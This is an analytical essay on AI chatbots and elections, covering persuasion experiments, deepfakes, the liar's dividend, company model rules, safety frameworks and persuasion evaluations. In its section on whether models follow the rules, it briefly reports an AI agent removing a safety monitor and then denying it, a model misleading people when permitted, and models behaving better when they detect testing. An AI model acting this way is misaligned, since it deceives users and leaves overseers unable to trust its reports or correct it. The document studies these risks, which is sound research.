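In the American election experiment, a conversation with the pro-Harris model raised the share of people choosing Harris by about 2 points, and about a third of the change in opinion remained a month later. If a campaign's chatbot reached 5% of voters and the opposing campaign had no chatbot, the gain a month later would be 0.05 × 2 × 1/3, or about 0.03 points. If 40% of voters used one assistant that favoured the same candidate and was equally persuasive, the gain would be about 0.27 points. In a two-candidate race, the gap between the candidates would change by twice as much,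 because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

Opinion on a local ballot measure could shift further. In Massachusetts, conversations about the psychedelic drugs measure shifted opinion by more than ten points, and little of such a shift would fade if the conversations took place just before the vote.

| Case | Voters reached | Effect on their vote (points) | Part that lasts | Change in share (points) | Change in gap (points) |
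|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, national race | 5% | 2 | 1/3 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| One slanted assistant, national race | 40% | 2 | 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Campaign chatbot, local measure | 5% | 10 | All | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Some elections are close enough for this to matter. In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 percentage points, Arizona by 0.31 and Wisconsin by 0.63. The slanted assistant could have reversed the results in Georgia and Arizona, but not in Wisconsin. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of about six million, and even the campaign chatbot would have moved more votes than that. But in most elections the margin is much larger, and none of the three cases would change the winner.

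A reach of 40% is plausible. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes an American survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. However, a few lines above the search results are much less exposure than a nine-minute conversation, and only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source on elections. A hidden slant may also persuade less than open argument. In the eight-week experiment, covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The same reduction would cut the assistant's effect from 0.27 points to about 0.03.

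The questions people ask may also limit an assistant's slant, since it has little room to favour a candidate when it gives the date of an election. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler of queries to Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and users asked for facts, such as election dates, much more often than for advice on whom to vote for.

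On the other hand, a campaign can't easily counter a slant in an assistant that its own supporters use every day. It can answer a rival's advertisement with its own, but it may not know that the slant exists.

A chatbot would need to reach the fewest voters in a local election. In a town with 3,000 voters, 5% is 150 people, and a ten-point effect on them would change 15 votes. But a few volunteers could knock on 150 doors in a weekend, so a chatbot would make a difference mainly if the campaign had no volunteers, or if the chatbot told voters things that a neighbour would be ashamed to say in person.

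### The cost of getting voters to talk

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots persuade and how hard it is to find people for them to persuade. In their first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

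The researchers then estimated the cost of one lasting change of opinion. They advertised conversations with a chatbot on Meta's social media platforms, first offering no reward and then offering $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

| Method | Cost per viewer or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded person |
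|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 reward, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues treated the two methods differently. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect. With the median answer, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded person. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost roughly $340 to $530. Chatbots may keep a larger share than advertisements, because someone who chooses to start a conversation is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to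 end. But even if chatbots keep their whole effect, advertisements are cheaper if they keep more than about 2% of theirs.

Newer models have since outperformed advertisements in experiments by some of the same researchers, which would lower the cost of persuading each person who talks to one. But it would not get more people to start a conversation. The advertisement with the $1 reward appeared to 8,253 people, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 opinions. These would be opinions about a policy, and a person can change her mind about college fees and still vote for the same party.

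So a campaign that has to recruit its listeners would struggle to reach even 5% of voters. Companies whose assistants people already use don't have this problem, and campaigns that text voters may have less of it.

### The sceptics' case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because misinformation is limited by demand, not supply. False stories are already free and plentiful online, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, seeks out most of the misinformation that gets read. More false stories would compete for the same limited attention. Since reliable news is far more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation overtook it.

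Simon and Altay, two of these researchers, add evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that voters are hard to persuade by any method. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They argue that better fakes would make little difference because people judge a video more by who shares it than by how realistic it looks, so that a blurry phone video from the BBC, for example, convinces more people than a sharp one from a stranger.

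They also doubt that people will adopt the politics of a chatbot they have grown close to, because even couples influence each other's politics only slightly. People mostly choose partners who already agree with them.

Finally, Simon and Altay point to the elections of 2023 and 2024, which many commentators had expected AI to disrupt. Various groups counted how much of the misleading or viral material involved AI.

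| Place | Material counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Misinformation found by fact-checkers on Meta's platforms | Less than 1% |

In Britain, researchers confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 general election. The best-known case in which a deepfake may have changed the result is Slovakia's 2023 election. A fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing election fraud went viral two days before the vote, and his party lost. But pro-Russian feeling and distrust of institutions were already widespread there, and nobody has shown that the recording decided the result.

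This is a strong case against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm elections, but a weaker one against other kinds of AI deception. The counts mostly cover public posts, images and recordings, so they would not include private conversations with a chatbot, and fact-checkers often cannot tell whether a model wrote a text. Advertisements are also a poor guide to the effects of conversations, which changed opinions considerably more in several experiments. Simon and Altay rightly note, however, that the participants were paid to pay attention.

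Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, the results would have differed noticeably from the polls. A swing of five or ten points would stand out, but polls are often wrong by two points or more, so nobody would notice a shift of 0.27 points, although it could decide a close election. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence does not rule out subtler effects, and that AI-made content could matter more where few other messages circulate, as in the pensioner's town. Most of the evidence cited in the 2023 article comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and its authors accept that the effects might be larger elsewhere.

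### The midterm elections of 2026

American political campaigns spent $187 million on promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of these advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). But total spending on advertisements had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*), so the AI-generated ones made up less than 3% of it.

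Some AI campaign videos were plainly deceptive. Xinhua describes one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards with the words "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

Even so, the side that used AI most did badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans in general suffered heavy losses. These results fit the sceptics' case but do not prove that the advertisements had no effect. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes.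 To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements.

Researchers are at least collecting better records. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive of AI-made political material, which researchers built partly because they thought stories about the worst deepfakes had exaggerated the problem. They included local and state races, where AI may have more influence than in national ones. The archive can show what campaigns made, but not how voters responded.

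The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap between experiments and real use for many of AI's dangers. Some have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain. The report says that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at influencing and manipulating people. It also warns that AI improves quickly while evidence of its risks emerges slowly, so governments may have to act before they know how large a risk is.

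### When many voters share one source

AI could make voters' decisions worse without favouring any party. Simon and Altay argue that people hear mistakes from friends and relatives every day without being badly misled, and that a chatbot's mistakes are not fundamentally different. This comparison is reasonable for one listener but less so for a whole electorate, because friends make many different mistakes, while a popular chatbot can give millions of people the same one.

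The jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 shows why this matters. Suppose that one of two options is better, that each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, because the mistakes mostly cancel out. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 26% of the time, because a large group also magnifies a small tendency to be wrong.

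A deceiver would have to reach almost the whole town to lower every voter's accuracy from 55% to 49%, but a shared source can do damage while reaching far fewer people. Suppose that 200 of the 1,001 voters follow one chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, and the other 801 decide independently and are right 55% of the time. When the chatbot is right, the majority almost certainly is too. When it is wrong, its 200 followers all vote wrongly, and about 441 of the others vote correctly. That is 60 votes short of a majority, and chance will almost never make up the difference. The majority is therefore right 90% of the time instead of 99.9%.

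The average voter in this example has become better informed. The 200 who follow the chatbot are right 90% of the time instead of 55%, which raises the town's average to 62%. Following the chatbot is a sensible choice for each of them, yet the town as a whole is about a hundred times as likely to choose wrongly.

The majority is much less likely to be wrong when voters follow different chatbots. Suppose 100 voters follow one chatbot and 100 follow another. If each chatbot is right 90% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time, because the voters misled by one chatbot can no longer outvote everyone else. But real chatbots may share many of their mistakes, which would reduce this benefit.

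A town has less to lose than the theorem implies, because voters have never been independent. They read the same newspapers, follow the same parties and talk to one another. If most of them used to rely on one bad source, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would be an improvement. Many elections also depend on what people value, in which case neither option is simply correct. The theorem applies best to factual parts of a decision, such as whether the old plant will fail within five years. It is a good reason to worry about one dominant assistant, even an accurate one, but it does not show that elections are getting worse.

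### Doubting genuine evidence

Convincing fakes can also help a politician escape true accusations, because people can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry about it as well as about voters believing fakes.

Some of this doubt is reasonable. Suppose the pensioner hears a recording in which a councillor takes a bribe from the company that will build the water plant. Beforehand, she thought he was as likely to be corrupt as honest. If he is corrupt, there is a 10% chance that a genuine recording will come out. When fakes are difficult to make, the chance of a fake one might be 0.1%, so a recording makes it about 99% likely that he is corrupt. If cheap tools raise the chance of a fake to 5%, whether or not he is corrupt, the same recording makes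 it only about 74% likely. The recording is now weaker evidence, so she is right to doubt it more, and an honest journalist will find it harder to convince her.

In 2024, many people claimed that photographs of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake, partly because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane stood at an angle to the crowd, that thousands of people had been there, and that journalists had taken their own photographs. Lies about public events are easy to disprove in this way, but a private conversation between a councillor and a builder has no such witnesses.

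The best test of the liar's dividend comes from Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and co-authors, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw a response the researchers had invented for the politician. Politicians kept more support when they called a written report false than when they apologised or said nothing. The same excuse was largely ineffective against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media. But the experiments predate realistic AI video, so the excuse may work better against video today.

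Simon and Altay think AI adds little to this old tactic, because people's loyalty to a politician matters more than whether the excuse is plausible. As Simon, Altay and Mercier point out, Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years before AI could have produced it. That is a fair point about committed supporters, who will accept almost any excuse, but it applies less to undecided voters like the pensioner, who have reason to doubt evidence that could plausibly be fake. Deepfakes may also have a wider effect. In a small German experiment, people found all types of media less credible after seeing deepfakes, even once they had learned that the deepfakes were fake.

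A voter who asks a chatbot whether a recording is real may not get much help. In tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Simon, Altay and Mercier caution that exaggerated alarm about AI may itself reduce trust in accurate news, which would make liars more believable when they dismiss real evidence as fake.

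### Effects beyond the vote

In a broader account of AI and democracy, Christopher Summerfield and co-authors distinguish three kinds of effect. Epistemic effects concern whether citizens can make informed choices, and include most of the deception described so far. Material effects concern democratic processes, such as elections. Foundational effects concern principles, such as whether power remains with the people. AI could help or harm democracy in each of these ways. For example, it could mislead voters, but it could also teach them about an issue or help opponents find common ground.

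An election can fail even if AI changes nobody's opinion of the candidates. Bode and Groome report that election officials consider public trust their most valuable asset and worry that AI-generated content could undermine it. If many voters wrongly believe that officials faked the count, the losers may refuse to accept a correct result. The estimate of 0.03 to 0.27 points counts only changed votes, so it does not cover this harm.

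Simon and Altay argue that attention to AI can distract from older threats to elections, such as rules that keep citizens from voting and the intimidation of election workers. A rule that wrongly removed 1% of eligible voters from the rolls, most of them supporters of one party, would affect a close result more than the slanted assistant in the estimate, and it would do so without deceiving anyone.

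## Safeguards in the models and at the companies that build them

Since most people will not check most of what a chatbot tells them, one remedy is to make the chatbot more reliable. *Truthful AI* (Owain Evans et al., 2021) proposes holding AI systems to a stricter standard of truth than people. The law punishes only some human falsehoods, such as fraud, perjury and defamation. A general ban on falsehoods would intrude on private life and make people afraid to speak, and courts would often have to establish what the speaker believed. These objections apply less to AI systems, and a developer can test thousands of a system's answers and correct every copy at once.

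### Negligent falsehoods and who would judge them

Evans and co-authors want AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. This standard does not require proof that the system meant to deceive, and it becomes stricter as systems improve.

Suppose the text of the water plant measure is online, and a chatbot with a search tool tells the pensioner that her tax will not rise. That is a negligent falsehood, because the chatbot could have looked it up. If the only copy is on paper in the county office, the chatbot may have had no way to find the answer. Sounding certain would still be negligent, since the chatbot could have recognised that it was guessing.

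Somebody has to decide which statements are negligent. Evans and co-authors suggest institutions that would test systems before release and others that would rule on their statements afterwards. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. A government that controlled the rulings could make every chatbot in the country repeat its version of events. Even an honest institution would sometimes be wrong, and all the chatbots would then make the same mistake.

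A judge that ruled only on claims with clear evidence, such as claims about election dates and tax rates, would be less worth capturing, but it could not rule on much of what campaigns argue about. Several competing judges would be harder to capture than one, although companies might pick the most lenient.

Without a public judge, each company decides for itself, and its own interests can influence the decision. Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation changed a day after Elon Musk objected to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's published rules as a way for more people to understand and help shape AI. Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them, but OpenAI still makes the decisions.

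### What the companies require of their models

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its rules for its models, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model should also strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model may take a side when someone asks it to but should otherwise be objective, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

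The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Its rule against lying covers deliberate omissions that would materially change what the user believes, so as written it forbids most paltering. But the rule is a default that an explicit instruction can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the approved answer is that the chatbot is not sure. In another, an operator has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about this instruction.

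OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, and the company can close an operator's account for breaking them. OpenAI also expects operators who restrict their users too much to lose customers to competitors. Competition may limit such restrictions when users notice them, but the pensioner cannot see that the campaign has told its chatbot to avoid the property tax, so she has no reason to switch to another.

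In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI also retained its promise not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes.

The 2025 version contains a fixed rule against helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. The model should refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech is for a general audience. If a 41-year-old father of two asks it to change his mind about a candidate, it should give him general arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him. Otherwise, as OpenAI points out, anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

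This rule addresses the smaller part of the problem, because personalisation added very little to persuasion in the British experiments. The rule permits the general arguments that produced most of the effect. The usage policies described in the 2025 version do ban political campaigning and mass political messaging, but OpenAI has to find the accounts responsible to enforce that ban.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about honesty. It says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, and this covers white lies and misleading impressions created with true statements. Operators may give Claude another name or forbid a topic, but they may not have it deceive users with false information. The rule applies to what Claude asserts as its own view, so it can still write a one-sided essay on request. On contested political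 questions, it should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic relaxed its ban on campaign material in 2025 but continued to forbid deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters.

Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, mainly restricts users, who may not use its models to mislead people about democratic processes. Its guidelines for the Gemini app call for several points of view on political subjects unless the user requests a particular one. xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives Grok, so outsiders can see some of the changes it makes. Under its August 2025 risk framework, xAI would release a model that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Few users put a chatbot under this much pressure, so the rate of dishonesty in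 ordinary use should be lower.

### Whether models follow the rules

Strict rules do not guarantee honest behaviour. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 misled people when its instructions allowed it to, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused, even though OpenAI lets operators override more of its honesty rules than Anthropic does. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Spec. A week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

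*SpecEval* (2025), an outside study, tried to measure how far AI models depart from their developers' rules. It broke the companies' documents into more than 100 separate rules, generated questions to test each one, and had the companies' own models judge whether the answers complied. This is a modest test, since a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by the company's own model. Across 16 models from six developers, the study still found compliance gaps of up to 20%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, was weak at avoiding political manipulation. The true gaps could be larger, because an AI judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

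Some of the failures may come from the rules themselves. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Most cases in this area are difficult, and no rule book can list every omission that would mislead a voter about a property tax. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* responds that models must learn to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in cases their instructions do not cover. That seems necessary, but judgement is harder for an outsider to check than a list of rules.

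### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Some companies also test whether a model could do severe harm before they release it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. DeepMind runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches that level. If a model reaches it, the company has to put safeguards in place and review the case for releasing the model. In November 2025, DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

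The definition leaves DeepMind a lot of discretion because it does not quantify words such as "substantially" and "severe". The shifts of opinion in the British experiments were arguably substantial, but nobody has shown that they lead to severe harm.

Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at DeepMind, show how difficult such testing is. They measured changes in beliefs and behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The results differed between subjects and countries, so a model that seems safe in conversations about health in Britain may not be safe in conversations about money in India. The use of manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether manipulation succeeded, so a company has to measure the effects on people rather than just count the techniques in transcripts.

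OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, rated models on persuasion from low to critical and did not allow the release of any model rated above medium after safeguards. GPT-4o scored just high enough to be rated medium. The framework now covers only capabilities that could cause severe new harm, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

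This position has some merit. A biological weapon could kill thousands of people before anyone reacted, whereas a company can usually change a persuasive chatbot once it notices a problem. A limit on persuasion could also block useful persuasion, such as talking someone out of a scam. But the bar of thousands of deaths excludes almost any harm to an election. The Spec also governs only how a model behaves, while the threshold in the old framework could have delayed the model's release. OpenAI removed that threshold a few months before the British experiments showed how much more persuasive post-training could make models.

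### Testing what a model attempts

Testing harmful persuasion on people is often unethical, because some of them might be persuaded. Matthew Kowal and co-authors avoid this problem in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, or APE. It measures whether a model tries to persuade, and works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a claim from a list that runs from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes.
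2. They tell the model to persuade a conversation partner of the claim. The partner is another language model playing a person with a particular starting opinion.
3. The two models talk for several turns.
4. A third model reads the persuader's messages and decides whether each one contains an attempt to persuade.

Because no person hears the arguments, the researchers could include subjects such as joining a terrorist group. They found that many leading models of the time often tried to persuade even on harmful subjects, and that removing a model's safeguards made it more likely to try.

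APE doesn't measure whether an attempt would have worked. Suppose one model attempts harmful persuasion in 90% of cases and moves people by 3 points when it does, while another attempts it in 20% and moves them by 12. The average effects per request are 2.7 and 2.4 points, so the two are almost equally dangerous despite their different APE scores. Refusals also give less protection against someone who keeps trying. If the second model's responses are independent of each other, ten requests have an 89% chance of producing at least one attempt (1 − 0.8^10).

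APE works best for claims that nobody should be promoting. It would count a model's argument for the water plant as an attempt to persuade, although that is ordinary advocacy. It would not show whether the model had left out the property tax.

### Comparing a chatbot with citizens' deliberation

DeliberationBench, the test by Hewitt and colleagues, measures chatbots' effects on people and uses deliberative polls as the standard for whether those effects are good or bad. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then state their opinions again. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as this process does, that is some reason to think its influence is legitimate.

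The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. New participants rated some of these proposals from 0 to 10, exchanged two to ten messages with a randomly chosen chatbot, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the chatbot. The rest talked about travel, which showed whether merely using a chatbot or answering the questions twice would change opinions. The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

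The positive correlation between the two held both for proposals on American politics and for proposals on how chatbots should behave. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so the discussion itself probably caused it. Opinions were also slightly further apart after the chatbot discussions, though not clearly more than after the travel conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be why the chatbots, unlike the polls, did not bring opponents together, but they did not test this.

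This approach partly avoids the problem of a captured judge, since nobody has to decide which opinion is correct. People only have to agree that the deliberation was fair. As the researchers acknowledge, someone still has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and that person can be biased.

The comparison also depends more on the direction of shifts in opinion than on their size. Suppose deliberation moves opinion on three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a chatbot moves it by +3, 0 and −3. The correlation is perfect, although the chatbot has three times as much influence. Similarly, a company could slant its chatbot on one proposal out of 65 and hardly change the overall correlation.

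Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models. That is mildly reassuring, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model (4,088 × 0.75 / 72), so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. The researchers also gave the models no side to argue, so they would have to repeat the test with a campaign's instructions to find out what its chatbot does.

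The standard goes out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All their participants were American. Nobody is likely to hold a deliberative poll on the pensioner's water plant. A chatbot might also influence people better than a poll does, for instance by telling them something the experts missed, but it would score worse on this test for doing so.

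### What company safeguards cannot reach

All these safeguards depend on a company being willing to apply them. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to persuade, as the British researchers did, or remove the training that makes it refuse, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copy. In August 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of a Russian group that used ChatGPT to promote a fake think tank, but it could not have cut off a group running an open model on its own computers.

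A persuasive model needs an audience, which the large companies' assistants already have and a campaign's chatbot usually lacks. Rules for the companies' assistants therefore cover the conversations that reach the most people. This argument works well for politics but poorly for fraud, because fraudsters call their victims themselves and don't need them to choose a particular chatbot.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is a problem even for companies that apply safeguards. GPT-4o still increased belief in conspiracy theories under a truth constraint. A checker that scores each claim would give the water plant's chatbot full marks if it said only true things and never mentioned the property tax. But if 60 of 100 residents surveyed afterwards said their bills would not rise, the deception would be obvious. Tests could therefore measure what people believe after talking to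 a chatbot, at least where the right answer is known. This costs more than checking claims automatically because it needs people.

Evans and co-authors suggest a quicker safeguard, which is to ask the chatbot follow-up questions. The pensioner could ask whether she would change her mind if she spent a day researching the subject. If the chatbot had left out something that would change her mind, and it never stated falsehoods, it would have to answer yes, and she would learn that something was missing. This is promising because it takes her only a few seconds. It works only if she thinks to ask, the chatbot is truthful about its own omissions, and the operator has not told it to deflect such questions.

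Finally, the companies mostly write their own rules, choose their own tests and decide what counts as a pass. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary. A company can drop a category of risk from its framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so weak safeguards at one company could lead others to weaken theirs.

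Defenders of self-regulation can point out that companies know their models best and suffer when a scandal breaks. Outsiders can also test models against the companies' published rules, as *SpecEval* did. But they can test only the model they are given, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Such a model may behave better for an examiner than for an ordinary user. The best evidence would come from real conversations, which the companies hold. An auditor could examine a random sample without learning who the users were, but in most places the law does not require companies to allow this.

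## Warnings, labels and help with checking

Company safeguards do not work against an operator who avoids them, so other proposals are meant to help the people who receive the messages. These include warnings before people talk to a chatbot, labels on AI-made content, and AI systems that check claims. Each has had some success in experiments, but a measure that makes people doubt false claims can also make them doubt true ones.

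### A short warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a four-sentence warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a model that tried to change their political opinions. In one experiment they discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other they discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5.

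Without the warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The warning reduced this change by 48.1% on average (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), but the average reduction in points was only about 2. This is less than half of 8.4 because the model's effect varied widely between topics, and an average of percentages can differ from a ratio of averages. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI in general.

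Some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this protected them no better than the general warning. Outside an experiment, a specific warning might still be more useful, because it would appear only when an operator had told the model to persuade. If the model has hidden instructions to persuade in one conversation in 20, a general warning makes people doubt the other 19 too.

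Orchinik and Rand point out that their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the warning may work differently on factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. They also did not test whether the warning weakens helpful persuasion. Participants read it just before a single conversation, and someone who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it. The water plant's campaign has no reason to show the pensioner a warning that would halve its chatbot's effect, so the company behind the model would have to show it.

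### When distrust protects a false belief

Distrust can also stop people from accepting a correction. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model, instructed not to invent evidence, argued for the view most academic economists share. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a longer message that added facts about OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

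Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when participants saw no message, by 0.93 with the shorter message and by 0.86 with the longer one, which weakened the correction by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 22.1% gave it up completely after the longer message, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message. Participants who saw the longer message wrote more and argued more, so they had not lost interest in the conversation, and they trusted AI less afterwards.

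Everything in the longer message was true, but each participant saw only half of Altman's record. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inauguration, and Republicans read about the $200,000 he gave to help re-elect Joe Biden. A politician who wanted voters to ignore chatbots' corrections could use the same method at almost no cost, and Trump already calls AI "woke". A neutral notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them weakened the correction significantly less. Even after the longer message, the correction kept most of its effect.

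The two studies used different warnings and topics, so they cannot show how one warning affects both lies and truths. But in both, the model mostly argued against what the participant already believed, and the warning helped people keep that belief. This is useful only if the belief was right. If the pensioner wrongly thinks that the measure abolishes her tax discount, a warning could make her less likely to believe a chatbot that truthfully corrects her.

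If warnings work by helping people keep their views, they should do little against a chatbot that agrees with the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" made no detectable difference. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but they were about as sure as before that they had been right, and no more willing to make amends. The study could have missed a small effect, but its result is roughly the reverse of Orchinik and Rand's, where influence fell but trust did not. One possible reason is that people can resist an opponent by keeping their opinion, but have to doubt themselves to resist flattery.

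### Discernment

Discernment is the ability to tell true information from false. According to the review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, researchers calculate it as the difference between people's ratings of real information and their ratings of misinformation. They prefer this to measuring belief in misinformation alone, because an intervention may lower belief in real information as well.

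Suppose the pensioner hears 100 claims from a chatbot, 80 of them true, and believes 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Her discernment is the difference between those percentages, 30 points. The table compares three imaginary warnings.

| Warning | True claims believed | False claims believed | Discernment (points) | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 | 68 |
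| Lowers both by 15 points | 55% | 25% | 30 | 59 |
| Halves both | 35% | 20% | 15 | 44 |
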